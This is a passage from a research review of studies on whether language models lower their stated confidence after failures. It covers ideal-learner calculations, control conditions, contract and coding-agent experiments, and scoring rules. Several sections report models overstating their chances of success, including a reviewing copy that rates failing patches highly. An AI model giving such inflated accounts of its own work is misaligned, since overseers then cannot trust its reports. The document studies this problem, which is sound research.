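Some persistence is therefore rational. After four successes in eight attempts, the ideal learner keeps a share of 0.56, whereas the model that still predicts 88% keeps 0.95. Only the difference of 0.39 needs explaining. The last two rows show how much luck matters in a short sequence, so researchers should calculate the ideal share from the outcomes each model received.

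When the outcomes match the true rate, the ideal share simplifies to

n₀ / (n₀ + n)

where n₀ is the number of earlier outcomes that the starting belief is worth. It is 10 for Beta(9, 1). Solving for n₀ shows what the stubborn model would have to believe. A share of 0.95 after eight outcomes implies n₀ = 152.

That might be reasonable. Developers train and test models on huge numbers of coding problems, and nobody knows how many past outcomes a model's 90% confidence should count for. Researchers can test this explanation by varying the number of outcomes they show. A learner with n₀ = 152 should fall to about 82% after 40 outcomes. If the model's confidence is still 88%, the implied n₀ has grown to 760, and no fixed starting belief can explain both results.

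The calculation also assumes that the model's ability is constant. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a system that assigns tasks to several language-model agents and uses a rule suited to changing ability. After each task, the system moves the agent's estimated success rate a tenth of the way towards 1 if the agent succeeded or 0 if it failed. The paper relates this rule to a Beta prior with a memory of about ten tasks. If the estimate started at 90% and the true rate was 50%, the average share of the initial gap remaining would be 0.43 after eight outcomes and 0.01 after 40. A learner that expects its ability to change should forget its old confidence faster, so the model at 88% looks worse by this standard.

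Other experiments have also compared models with an ideal learner. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave models fictitious advice with a fictitious stated accuracy, which made it possible to calculate the right confidence from each model's initial confidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures the correlation between a model's changes in belief and the ideal changes. Correlation would miss much of what matters for persistence, because a model that always moved in the right direction, but only a tenth as far as it should, would score a perfect 1.

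### What the controls rule out

Several comparison groups can rule out other explanations for a fall in confidence after feedback. Each gets the same tasks and measurements, and only the material between them differs.

Experiments should include a control group that gets no feedback in a conversation of the same length, because a long run of feedback could lower stated confidence through its length alone. In Tran's dialogues, stated confidence changed with the number of turns. The probability a model gave to its answer being true, when asked to evaluate it, changed when the model was explicitly contradicted. Researchers therefore need to record more than one measure of confidence.

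An experiment on people shows why it is useful to compare reliance with and without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gave participants advice from a language model that consistently argued for false answers. Participants who learned the correct answer after each round relied on the model less. Without feedback, the model still changed people's minds even in the final trials, 89% of the time when they had started with low confidence and 44% when they had started with high confidence.

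False and shuffled feedback test in different ways whether the content of the feedback matters. Suppose a model succeeds on four of eight tasks. Shuffled feedback still reports four successes but attaches them to the wrong tasks. The model can still learn its overall success rate, so its average confidence should fall, but it can't learn which kinds of task it fails. False feedback changes the reported success rate, for example by telling the model that it succeeded on seven of the eight tasks. In that case, the confidence of the ideal learner from the example stays at 89%. A model whose confidence falls just as far in the false-feedback group is not responding to the reported outcomes.

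Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, ran checks of this kind on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 397B. Their method, XCONF, stores a model's past tasks with its stated confidence, the outcome and a lesson the model wrote afterwards. For a new task, it retrieves 50 similar records, shows them to the model and asks for a revised confidence. Shuffling the stored outcomes ruined the estimate, and hiding them removed the benefit, so the improvement depended on the outcomes and not just on the extra text. However, the final estimate is the average of the model's revised confidence and the success rate in the retrieved records. Including the success rate corrects overconfidence even if the records have no effect on the model's own confidence.

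A message telling a model that it failed is also discouraging, and models respond strongly to discouraging text. A separate control is therefore to use discouraging text that carries no information. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, interrupted models just before they finished reasoning and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". Neither sentence carried any information about the question. The models then continued reasoning and either answered or called a tool for help.

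Across nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families, the sentence of doubt raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the sentence of confidence. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. But in the open models, a median of 42% of the changed decisions matched what the model could do unaided, only two points better than random selection. Saxena and Upadhyay also included a neutral sentence and a version with no sentence. A feedback experiment needs similar control conditions, or researchers may mistake a general shift towards caution for learning.

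Testing a model in new domains shows how broadly it applies what it has learned. After failing at Python tasks, a model might conclude that its confidence is too high everywhere, or only that it is bad at Python. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy. The part of the trained confidence that tracked accuracy did not carry over well to other question sets, which is a reason to expect the narrower conclusion. A high persistence share in a new domain may still be rational, because a poor record in Python may be weak evidence about performance in history. The ideal learner therefore needs an assumption about how closely the two domains are related.

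Even within one domain, a model may learn which tasks are hard for every model without learning anything about itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving each model another model's record on the same tasks. On five of six question sets, discrimination fell by only 0.03 to 0.06 AUROC, so most of the useful information was not specific to the model.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter check in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*. Their "persistent calibration" means confidence that stays accurate as training changes what a model knows, which is unrelated to persistence as defined here. They selected questions that one training checkpoint of a model answered correctly and another answered wrongly. Both checkpoints answered the same question, so its difficulty can't explain which answer deserves more confidence. For Marin 8B on *Jeopardy!*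 questions, confidence based on how often the model produced the same answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions and 0.760 on the selected ones.

Finally, the experiment needs several wordings of both the feedback and the request for confidence. Kim and Kang showed that rewording the prompt can greatly change the token probability of an unchanged answer, so a single wording could hide or mimic an effect of feedback. The contract experiment used one main prompt, which told models that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. This instruction was present from the start, so it can't by itself explain a later fall in confidence, but it did give the models the conclusion they were supposed to draw from the outcomes.

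### When only attempted tasks have outcomes

The contract experiment showed a model the outcomes of only the contracts it accepted. This biases the evidence, though real work is often similar, since nobody finds out whether a declined job would have succeeded.

Suppose a model's confidence starts at 90%, but it would succeed on only 50 of 100 tasks. It attempts the 60 tasks it is most confident about and succeeds on 39 of them, or 65%. If it takes this as its general success rate, its confidence will settle at 65% however many outcomes it sees. Its persistence share is then 0.38, even though it ignored none of the evidence it received.

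A cautious model also gathers less evidence because it attempts fewer tasks. With the Beta(9, 1) belief, a model that attempts all eight tasks and succeeds on half should end with a share of 0.56. A model that attempts only four and succeeds on half should end with 0.71, so it appears more persistent because it has less evidence. A model that stops accepting contracts gets no further evidence that could show its confidence has become too low.

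Researchers can avoid both problems by revealing the outcome of every task, including declined ones. Barkan and colleagues could have done this, because they had already tested the models on every task. If some outcomes stay hidden, the ideal learner must receive the same outcomes as the model and account for how the model selected them.

### A trait of the model or a signal about the answer

Persistence share describes average confidence, which may have little to do with individual answers. Some people sound sure of everything, and because their confidence is a trait, it doesn't help a listener decide which of their statements to believe. A model's confidence is a useful signal only if it is higher on the answers the model gets right than on the ones it gets wrong.

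In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) tested this in July 2026. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. Six models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence in each match. Lee then calculated the correlation between stated confidence and correctness for each model.

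| Model | Mean confidence (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Average confidence differed by up to 26 points between models, so a stated 88% was better evidence that the answer came from Gemini or DeepSeek than that it was correct.

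These correlations would probably not hold for ordinary questions. Lee used only three texts, and chose them because they contradict a stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote formally, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. A model that is most confident when an answer fits the stereotype will be wrong on these texts and might be right on most others. The narrow range of confidence also limits the correlations. The significance tests treat the three matches in a session as independent, although each match constrains the others.

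Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a different task and a much larger sample. Six Gemma and Llama models saw pairs of words and later had to say whether the user had supplied the second word or the model had generated it. The model's identity predicted confidence far better than any other factor, and correctness did not significantly predict it. But correctness did predict confidence in an easier version, where the models judged each pair straight away. Evidently, the same model's confidence can track correctness on one task and reflect little more than the model's general tendency on another.

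If confidence is mostly a trait, feedback could lower average confidence from 88% to the true rate and reduce the persistence share to zero without making the model any better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. The results therefore have to include discrimination before and after the evidence, along with the persistence share and the decision weight.

### The closest existing experiments

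No published study found as of October 2026 runs the whole test. The contract experiment comes closest because it tracks both confidence and decisions as failures accumulate. However, it reports no comparison groups that received either no feedback or false feedback, so it can't show how much of any change the outcomes caused.

Ranjan and colleagues compared models with and without feedback. Telling the models after each answer whether it was right lowered their confidence, especially in longer conversations and for words they had made up themselves. Average accuracy stayed at about 57%. In most of the models, confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, although the researchers could not calculate the link between confidence and correctness in more than half of the cases, often because the model had given the same confidence throughout. The models did not have to use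 their confidence to make a decision, so the experiment can't show whether the decision weight of confidence changed.

Lee's study did not test whether models relied less on their confidence after it had misled them. In 603 sessions, the models learned the correct matches and explained their mistakes, but every session started afresh, so they had no chance to apply the lesson. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it saw the texts without added context. Lee suggests presenting the answers again in a new order within the same session. But that test would need new texts, because a model that has just seen the correct matches can repeat them.

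## Do models lower their confidence when told they have failed?

In *Assessment of GPT-4's performance in a USMLE-based case study*, Dhakal, Singh and colleagues (2024) put 100 questions to GPT-4, most of them from the American medical licensing exam. They asked for its confidence before and after each question, and in one version they also told it whether its answer was right. Its median confidence was 0.9 throughout, and the feedback made no significant difference to any of the four confidence measures.

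This is weak evidence that GPT-4 ignored feedback, because its confidence of 0.9 was about right. With feedback, it answered 88 of the 100 questions correctly, so most of the messages confirmed its answers. A better test would use a model whose accuracy is far below its confidence.

### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench before attempting it. They warned the models that failing a problem they had claimed they could solve would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

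In the contract experiment, a model that accepted one of the nine contracts could gain or lose a dollar. It wrote the code and was then told whether the code had passed the tests and how much money it had made so far. The earlier contracts, decisions, code and outcomes stayed in the conversation. The models were also instructed to decline any contract they were not confident about.

GPT-4.1's average estimate and acceptance rate were almost the same on the ninth contract as on the first, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and its profit grew. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above the true rate of 50%.

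An estimate above 50% can still be reasonable, since the ideal learner described earlier would be at 72% after four successes in eight attempts. GPT-4.1's result is more telling because its estimate barely moved. The paper charts each model's averages without printing the values, so the charts don't give an exact persistence share.

The averages also don't show whether GPT-4.1 responded to its own record, because they combine all 512 sequences. In 74 of them, at least six of the first eight tasks were unsolvable, and in another 74, at most two were. The model could have lowered its estimates after unlucky runs and raised them after lucky ones, leaving the average flat. Comparing the two groups' estimates on the ninth contract would test this without a new experiment.

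The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made much more money by the end of the sequence, but they had become only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Most of their extra profit came from declining more contracts. Half of the tasks were solvable, so the expected profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A rise in profit after failures doesn't show that a model has learned which tasks it fails, because it may only have raised the confidence it requires before accepting a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 85% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 5 cents per contract. If it becomes more cautious and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents. Both results are possible with exactly the same confidence estimates, at an AUROC of about 0.70.

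### Rational decisions from inflated estimates

Barkan and colleagues describe the models' decisions as approximately rational given their estimates. For each level of running profit, they found the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A rational model at its threshold p should be indifferent between taking the contract and keeping what it has:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

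Here u(w) is the value the model places on having w dollars. The researchers set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then calculated the other values from the thresholds. For example, if a model with no profit needs 70% confidence to accept, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is about −2.33. This means that losing a dollar counts more than twice as much in the model's decisions as gaining one.

The calculated value rose with profit for every model, as it should for a rational decision-maker, but the equation guarantees this result. It makes each extra dollar worth (1 − p)/p times the previous one, which is positive for any threshold p between 0% and 100%. The evidence for rationality is therefore that the models kept to a threshold, which may have been easier because they wrote the estimate and the decision in the same reply.

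If the models act on their estimates, better estimates would lead to better decisions. A model that accepts any contract it gives at least a 70% chance of success will accept one it rates at 85%, even if the real chance is 50%. If it lowered its estimate to 50%, it would decline the contract under the same rule. Correcting the estimates would not help a model that ignored them when deciding.

The fitted values show that most models became less cautious once they had lost more than two dollars. This is slight evidence against the idea that Claude Sonnet 3.5 declined so many contracts because failure had raised its threshold for accepting them, though running profit is only a rough guide to how many failures a model has seen.

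### When confidence falls across the board

Ranjan and colleagues tested whether models could tell their own words from the user's, and found that feedback reduced the models' confidence. The odds of a rating above any given point on the six-point confidence scale were 14% lower with feedback (odds ratio 0.86). A model with a 50% chance of giving a rating of 5 or 6 without feedback would have about a 46% chance with it.

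The effect was larger in some conditions. The odds fell by about half both for words the model had generated and for user-supplied words in the longer conversations. These estimates assume that the 0.86 applies to user-supplied words in the shorter conversations, as is usual in this kind of statistical model.

The models' confidence fell with feedback, but tens of thousands of answers showed no improvement in the link between confidence and correctness. Within a conversation, the models' average rating was 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with feedback. Both differences are tiny on a six-point scale.

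A general fall in confidence can remove the overconfidence gap without calibrating the model. In the earlier calibration example, five of the ten invented answers were rated at 95% and five at 85%, and average confidence was 40 points too high. If feedback lowers every rating by 40 points, average confidence matches the share of answers that are right. But 80% of the answers now rated at 55% are right, compared with only 20% of those rated at 45%. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.40 to 0.25, whereas changing the two ratings to 80% and 20% would reduce it to zero. To make that change, the model has to learn that its 85% answers are wrong far more often than its 95% answers.

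An overconfident model that becomes less confident whenever a conversation continues will look better calibrated after feedback, whatever the feedback contains. In Tran's dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, one more user turn reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence, but increased the ECE of the token-based score and did not change the probability the model gave to its answer being true. Stated confidence also fell in dialogues where the model's accuracy was rising.

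Feedback can also change how well a model does the task. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 12B began systematically reversing its answers, attributing its own words to the user and the user's words to itself. Lower confidence would then be appropriate, but only because the feedback had made the model's answers worse.

Llama 3.3 70B became better at the task in the shorter conversations. Among the words supplied by the user, its confidence also followed correctness more closely with feedback than without it. When the researchers pooled all of its answers, however, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.34, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The pooled figure was low because the model's confidence differed between user-supplied words and the others, so that figure alone could mislead readers about the effect of feedback.

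Each message told the model whether it had identified the source correctly, whether its rating was within the permitted range, and the overall verdict, but not whether its confidence had been too high. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a bare verdict may lower confidence without making it more informative because it doesn't explain why an answer was wrong. They contrast the models with weather forecasters, who check their forecasts every day and are very well calibrated. But forecasters also learn little more than whether it rained, so comparing many outcomes with the probabilities stated beforehand may matter more than an explanation of each mistake.

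### A scored record of past confidence

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a record that made this comparison for them. (Barkan and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work, from 2025, as similar to their contract experiment.) A model first plays 50 rounds of a game with questions from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each question has four options. The model chooses one and states a confidence c between 25% and 99%, then receives a score:

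- if right, 30 × log₂(4c)
- if wrong, 30 × log₂(4(1 − c) / 3)

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The model gets the best average score by stating its true chance of being right, which makes this a strictly proper scoring rule.

Fang and colleagues then place a written record of the game before each new question and add an instruction to think step by step. For every round, the record lists the model's choice, its confidence, the correct choice, the score, and the running accuracy and average confidence. It also includes the label "overconfident" if the model's average confidence is more than five points above its accuracy.

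They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b on academic questions from MMLU-Pro, trivia from TriviaQA and school mathematics from GSM8K. The full method reduced average ECE by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. The researchers also tested the record and the reasoning instruction separately to see what each contributed. The values below are ECEs averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Neither | Record only | Reasoning only | Both |
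|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

Most of the 58% reduction came from the reasoning instruction, which doesn't mention a model's past failures. The instruction raised the models' average accuracy from 64% to 78%, so their high confidence became more justified. The record alone reduced average ECE by only a tenth.

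The clearest example is Llama on school mathematics. Without reasoning, it got 13% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.833, which implies an average confidence of about 96% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. With the full method, it got 82% right and had an ECE of 0.106. If its average confidence had stayed at 96%, the rise in accuracy alone would have lowered the ECE to about 0.14.

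With the record but no reasoning, Llama got 12% of these questions right and its ECE was 0.770. On the same assumption, its confidence fell from 96% to about 89%, a persistence share of 0.92. Even an ideal learner might not have lowered its confidence to 12%, because the record came from a different kind of question. The record showed that Llama tended to be overconfident, but not how badly it would do at arithmetic without working through the steps.

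The record lowered ECE by an average of 0.032 without reasoning and 0.036 with it, which gives little support to Fang and colleagues' argument that reasoning helps a model apply the record to each new question. Only gpt-oss-20b benefited much more from the record with the reasoning instruction (its ECE fell by 0.040 instead of 0.010).

The record improved how well confidence separated successes from failures in some models but not in others. Without the reasoning instruction, it raised the AUROC of Gemma's confidence from 0.558 to 0.651 and Llama's from 0.565 to 0.606. In the reasoning models o3-mini and gpt-oss-20b, AUROC started at about 0.72 and fell by about 0.03. So the record did more than lower confidence overall only in the two models that started with the lowest AUROC.

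The effect carried over from questions about misconceptions to other subjects. On trivia, the record alone reduced Llama's ECE from 0.199 to 0.170. Fang and colleagues infer that the model's overconfidence is a stable tendency that a single game can reveal. But a label saying that the model is overconfident could lower its ratings on any subject, even if the 50 rounds above it had no effect. The experiments didn't test the label alone or a record with shuffled or false outcomes, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

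### More rounds and better incentives made little difference

If models learned from the outcomes, more outcomes should change their confidence further. Fang and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma between 10 and 100 rounds, always with the reasoning instruction, and no number was consistently best. For Llama on school mathematics, ECE was 0.077 after 10 rounds and 0.106 after 50. On academic questions, it rose from 0.329 after 50 rounds to 0.382 after 100. The researchers suggest that ten rounds are enough to reveal the model's tendency and that a longer record obscures it. The lack of consistent improvement would also be expected if the models were responding mainly to the label.

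The choice of scoring rule mattered little either. In an alternative version, a right answer earned c − ¼ and a wrong answer lost the same amount. Fang and colleagues describe this rule as strictly proper, but it isn't. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected score is

(2q − 1) × (c − ¼)

Whenever q is above 50%, the expected score rises with c, so the model should always state the maximum of 99%. With a true chance of 60%, stating 99% gives about twice the average score of stating 60%. This rule rewards overconfidence, yet it produced an average ECE only 0.011 higher than the logarithmic rule did. The models evidently did not adjust their confidence to maximize their scores. If they learned anything from the record, it was probably from the outcomes, the comparison of accuracy with confidence, or the label, all of which were present under both rules.

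### Whether to show the failures or describe them

In the contract experiment, the models saw the failed attempts, including the code that had not worked. *REHEARSE* instead lists each result, with running averages and a label. The difference may matter because a model can copy a failed attempt that appears in the conversation.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message were added to the transcript, every model became more likely to write exactly the same call again. When the models chose the most probable token at each step, they repeated the failed call in full on 19% of the test items, compared with none before it was added. Most of the increase remained when a neutral message replaced the error, so the main cause was having the call in the transcript. The error message itself made a repeat slightly more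 likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again.

The models had been very unlikely to make these calls. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found the same effect for game moves that a model would not have played. However, moves it was about to play became less likely after they failed, although the model still repeated many of them. The failure of an intended action therefore had some corrective effect, but copying may have weakened it.

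GPT-4.1's confidence might have stayed high for a similar reason. It wrote each estimate on the same line as its decision, so its earlier estimates were probably still in the conversation when the next contract arrived. A model may repeat "90%" because the figure already appears several times in the conversation. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it would be easy to do by running the contracts with the old estimates deleted and the outcomes kept.

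Another option is to have a second model analyze the failures. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered a set of questions and stated its confidence. A critic model then diagnosed each wrong answer and judged whether the stated confidence had been appropriate. The system grouped these diagnoses into a report of recurring problems, which an optimizer model used to rewrite GPT-4.1's instructions. After several rounds, the researchers chose the version of the instructions that best balanced task score and calibration on separate questions.

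With GPT-5 as the optimizer, GPT-4.1's accuracy on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of text, rose from 55.5% to 68.4%. The Brier score of its confidence improved from 0.438 to 0.241. Higher accuracy alone would have produced part of this improvement, because a model that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its error rate. Such a model's score would have fallen from 0.445 to 0.316. GPT-4.1's score was 0.007 better than this at the start and 0.075 better at the end, so its confidence did become more useful.

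With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the optimizer, accuracy rose to 64.6% and the Brier score fell to 0.346. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have scored 0.354. GPT-4.1's confidence was therefore hardly more useful than before, and nearly all of the improvement in its Brier score came from answering more questions correctly.

GPT-4.1's confidence barely changed when it saw its own failed contracts, but it can change when another model turns its failures into suitable instructions. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions were different and GPT-4.1 rated answers it had already reasoned about instead of tasks it had yet to attempt. It may also have followed the new instructions without inferring anything about its own reliability.

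Adding a few examples to the prompt does not reliably make a model's confidence more accurate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) added three examples from the training questions before asking Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for their confidence. All three models' Brier scores improved slightly on school mathematics but worsened on trivia, where Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.246 to 0.272 (lower is better).

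The strongest evidence that models can use individual outcomes still comes from XCONF, Zhang and colleagues' store of past tasks, because shuffling the stored outcomes ruined its estimates. But XCONF differs from the contract experiment in several ways at once, including the number of outcomes, their relevance to the new task and the accompanying written lessons. A useful next experiment would give the same model the same outcomes as a full transcript, as a table and as a single sentence such as "you expected to succeed on 90% of these tasks and succeeded on 50%".

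### Which models learned

In the contract experiment, more capable models generally learned more from their results, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Claude Sonnet model. GPT-4.5 improved its profits greatly, while GPT-4.1's profits stayed near zero. Models didn't have to start out good at telling which problems they would solve in order to learn. On the 1,140 separate problems, most Claude models were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models, yet the Sonnet models were among those that gained most from experience.

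The choice of tasks may have made the contracts easier than real work. Either all the models had solved a given problem or all had failed it, so a model could do well just by recognizing what is hard for language models in general. The solvable and unsolvable tasks should therefore have been relatively easy to tell apart, which makes the weak learning more striking.

The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, and there appears to be no published replication with models released in 2026. XCONF worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it gives models much more help than a list of failures does.

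Letting the models reason could also change the result. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off for the contracts because a model might otherwise solve a short coding problem privately before stating its chance of success. They suggest repeating the experiment with tasks that take many steps and tool calls, which a model can't complete by reasoning alone. They used such tasks in another experiment, where the models could reason but weren't told whether they had succeeded.

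## Does confidence fall when evidence mounts but no one gives a verdict?

In the contract experiment, a message after each attempt told the model whether its code had worked. Models in ordinary use seldom get such verdicts. A coding assistant sees error messages and its own half-finished changes, and a chatbot sees a user disagree, but nobody tells either how often it has been right. The model has to infer from this evidence that it is probably failing.

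### Twenty sketches

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had people and chatbots play a game like Pictionary, in which they guessed the word that an amateur's quick sketch represented. The players began with five practice sketches and saw the right answer to each. They then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right, guessed all 20 without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. There were 164 human players, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times in May and June 2024.

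| Player | Predicted before | Estimated after | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.9 |

Both models became more overconfident after playing, while people became slightly less so. Bittel's university news article about the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, quotes Cash as saying that language models often fail to learn from their own behavior.

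However, nobody had told Gemini that its 20 guesses were wrong. A model that can't recognize a sketch may also be unable to see that its guess doesn't fit, and then it gets no evidence of failure from the game. People had no feedback either, but their average error in estimating their own score fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on their experience of the task, such as how easily a word came to mind, and that chatbots may have nothing equivalent.

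Gemini did get feedback on the five sketches in the practice round. If they were as hard for it as the others, it got all five wrong in about four games out of five. Its prediction of 10 out of 20 may still have been reasonable, since the ideal learner described earlier, which starts at 90% with the weight of ten past outcomes, would fall to 60% after five failures and predict 12. The researchers didn't ask for a prediction before the practice round, so the results don't show whether that round lowered Gemini's confidence. The later rise from 10.0 to 14.4 is harder to defend, because the only new material was Gemini's own guesses and the confidence it had stated in each.

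### Confidence while the work goes on

A rational estimate can rise or fall on any one task, but its average over many tasks shouldn't rise predictably. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance of success on each of 100 tasks. If half of them start well and its estimates for those rise to 90%, its estimates for the rest should fall to about 50%, which keeps the average at 70%. A predictable rise to 80% would mean the estimates should have started at 80%. If the first estimates are too high, the average should fall as the work shows which tasks are going badly.

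Barkan and colleagues tested whether confidence fell during a task in five OpenAI models and five Claude models. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source software. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as opening a file or running a test. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every call and again after it submitted its answer.

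All ten models were overconfident. GPT-4o, the weakest of them at the tasks, was the only one whose average estimate fell substantially. All the Claude Sonnet models raised their estimates as they worked, moving further from their true success rates. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so after the first few steps it distinguished the two groups better than it had at the start. Then confidence on the failing tasks caught up, and it distinguished them less well than at the start. These models' confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which hopeless runs to stop if it is read early. Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to tell the two groups apart when asked to reflect on the answer they had submitted.

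In the contract experiment, the Sonnet models were among those that learned most from being told they had failed. Here they had only the signs of failure in their own work, and they grew more confident. Those signs can be faint, since a model may fix the fault it can see and pass its own test but still fail the hidden tests that decide the score.

### When a second copy watches

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence fell as the work progressed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that requires changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted each task. A second copy read the record of the attempt at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, and each time estimated the chance of success. In a separate test, another copy reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

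| Model | Solved | Estimate at ¼ | At ½ | At ¾ | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The share of the overconfidence gap that persisted from the first checkpoint to the third was 0.38 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.69 for Gemini and −0.32 for Claude, which ended up underconfident. But Claude also became worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Its estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by only 38 on attempts that failed, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, close to guessing. GPT-5.2 Codex's AUROC stayed near 0.53 throughout. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, the rise could be luck.

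The doubt had also gone by the time a copy of the model reviewed the finished patch. Claude's average estimate of success rose from 17% when attempts were three-quarters complete to 61% when the same attempts were finished, although only 27% of them were right. A coherent patch seems to reassure the reviewer whether or not it works. In one case, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before any code existed, a copy put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing copy raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

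The two studies may disagree about the direction because they differed in whom they asked and what they asked. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer and told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion, which invites doubt about any half-finished job. The models and tasks also differed, and nobody has run the same models under both procedures. In both studies, however, average confidence depended heavily on the stage of the work and much less on whether it was going wrong.

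Some of the change in confidence could come just from the conversation getting longer. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models a question and followed it with four neutral requests, such as to elaborate or explain. By the fifth turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had fallen by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had changed by less than one point. Nearly all of Claude's fall was on open-ended questions. These changes are small compared with those in the coding studies.

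The study is weak evidence because it used only 15 questions per model and its calibration figures are hard to believe. Gemini's reported calibration error dropped from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the same questions repeatedly in fresh conversations, even though nothing carried over between them.

### Two debaters who both expect to win

A debate gives a model more direct evidence than work that is going badly, because an opponent spells out the case against it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, staged 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech the model that gave it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

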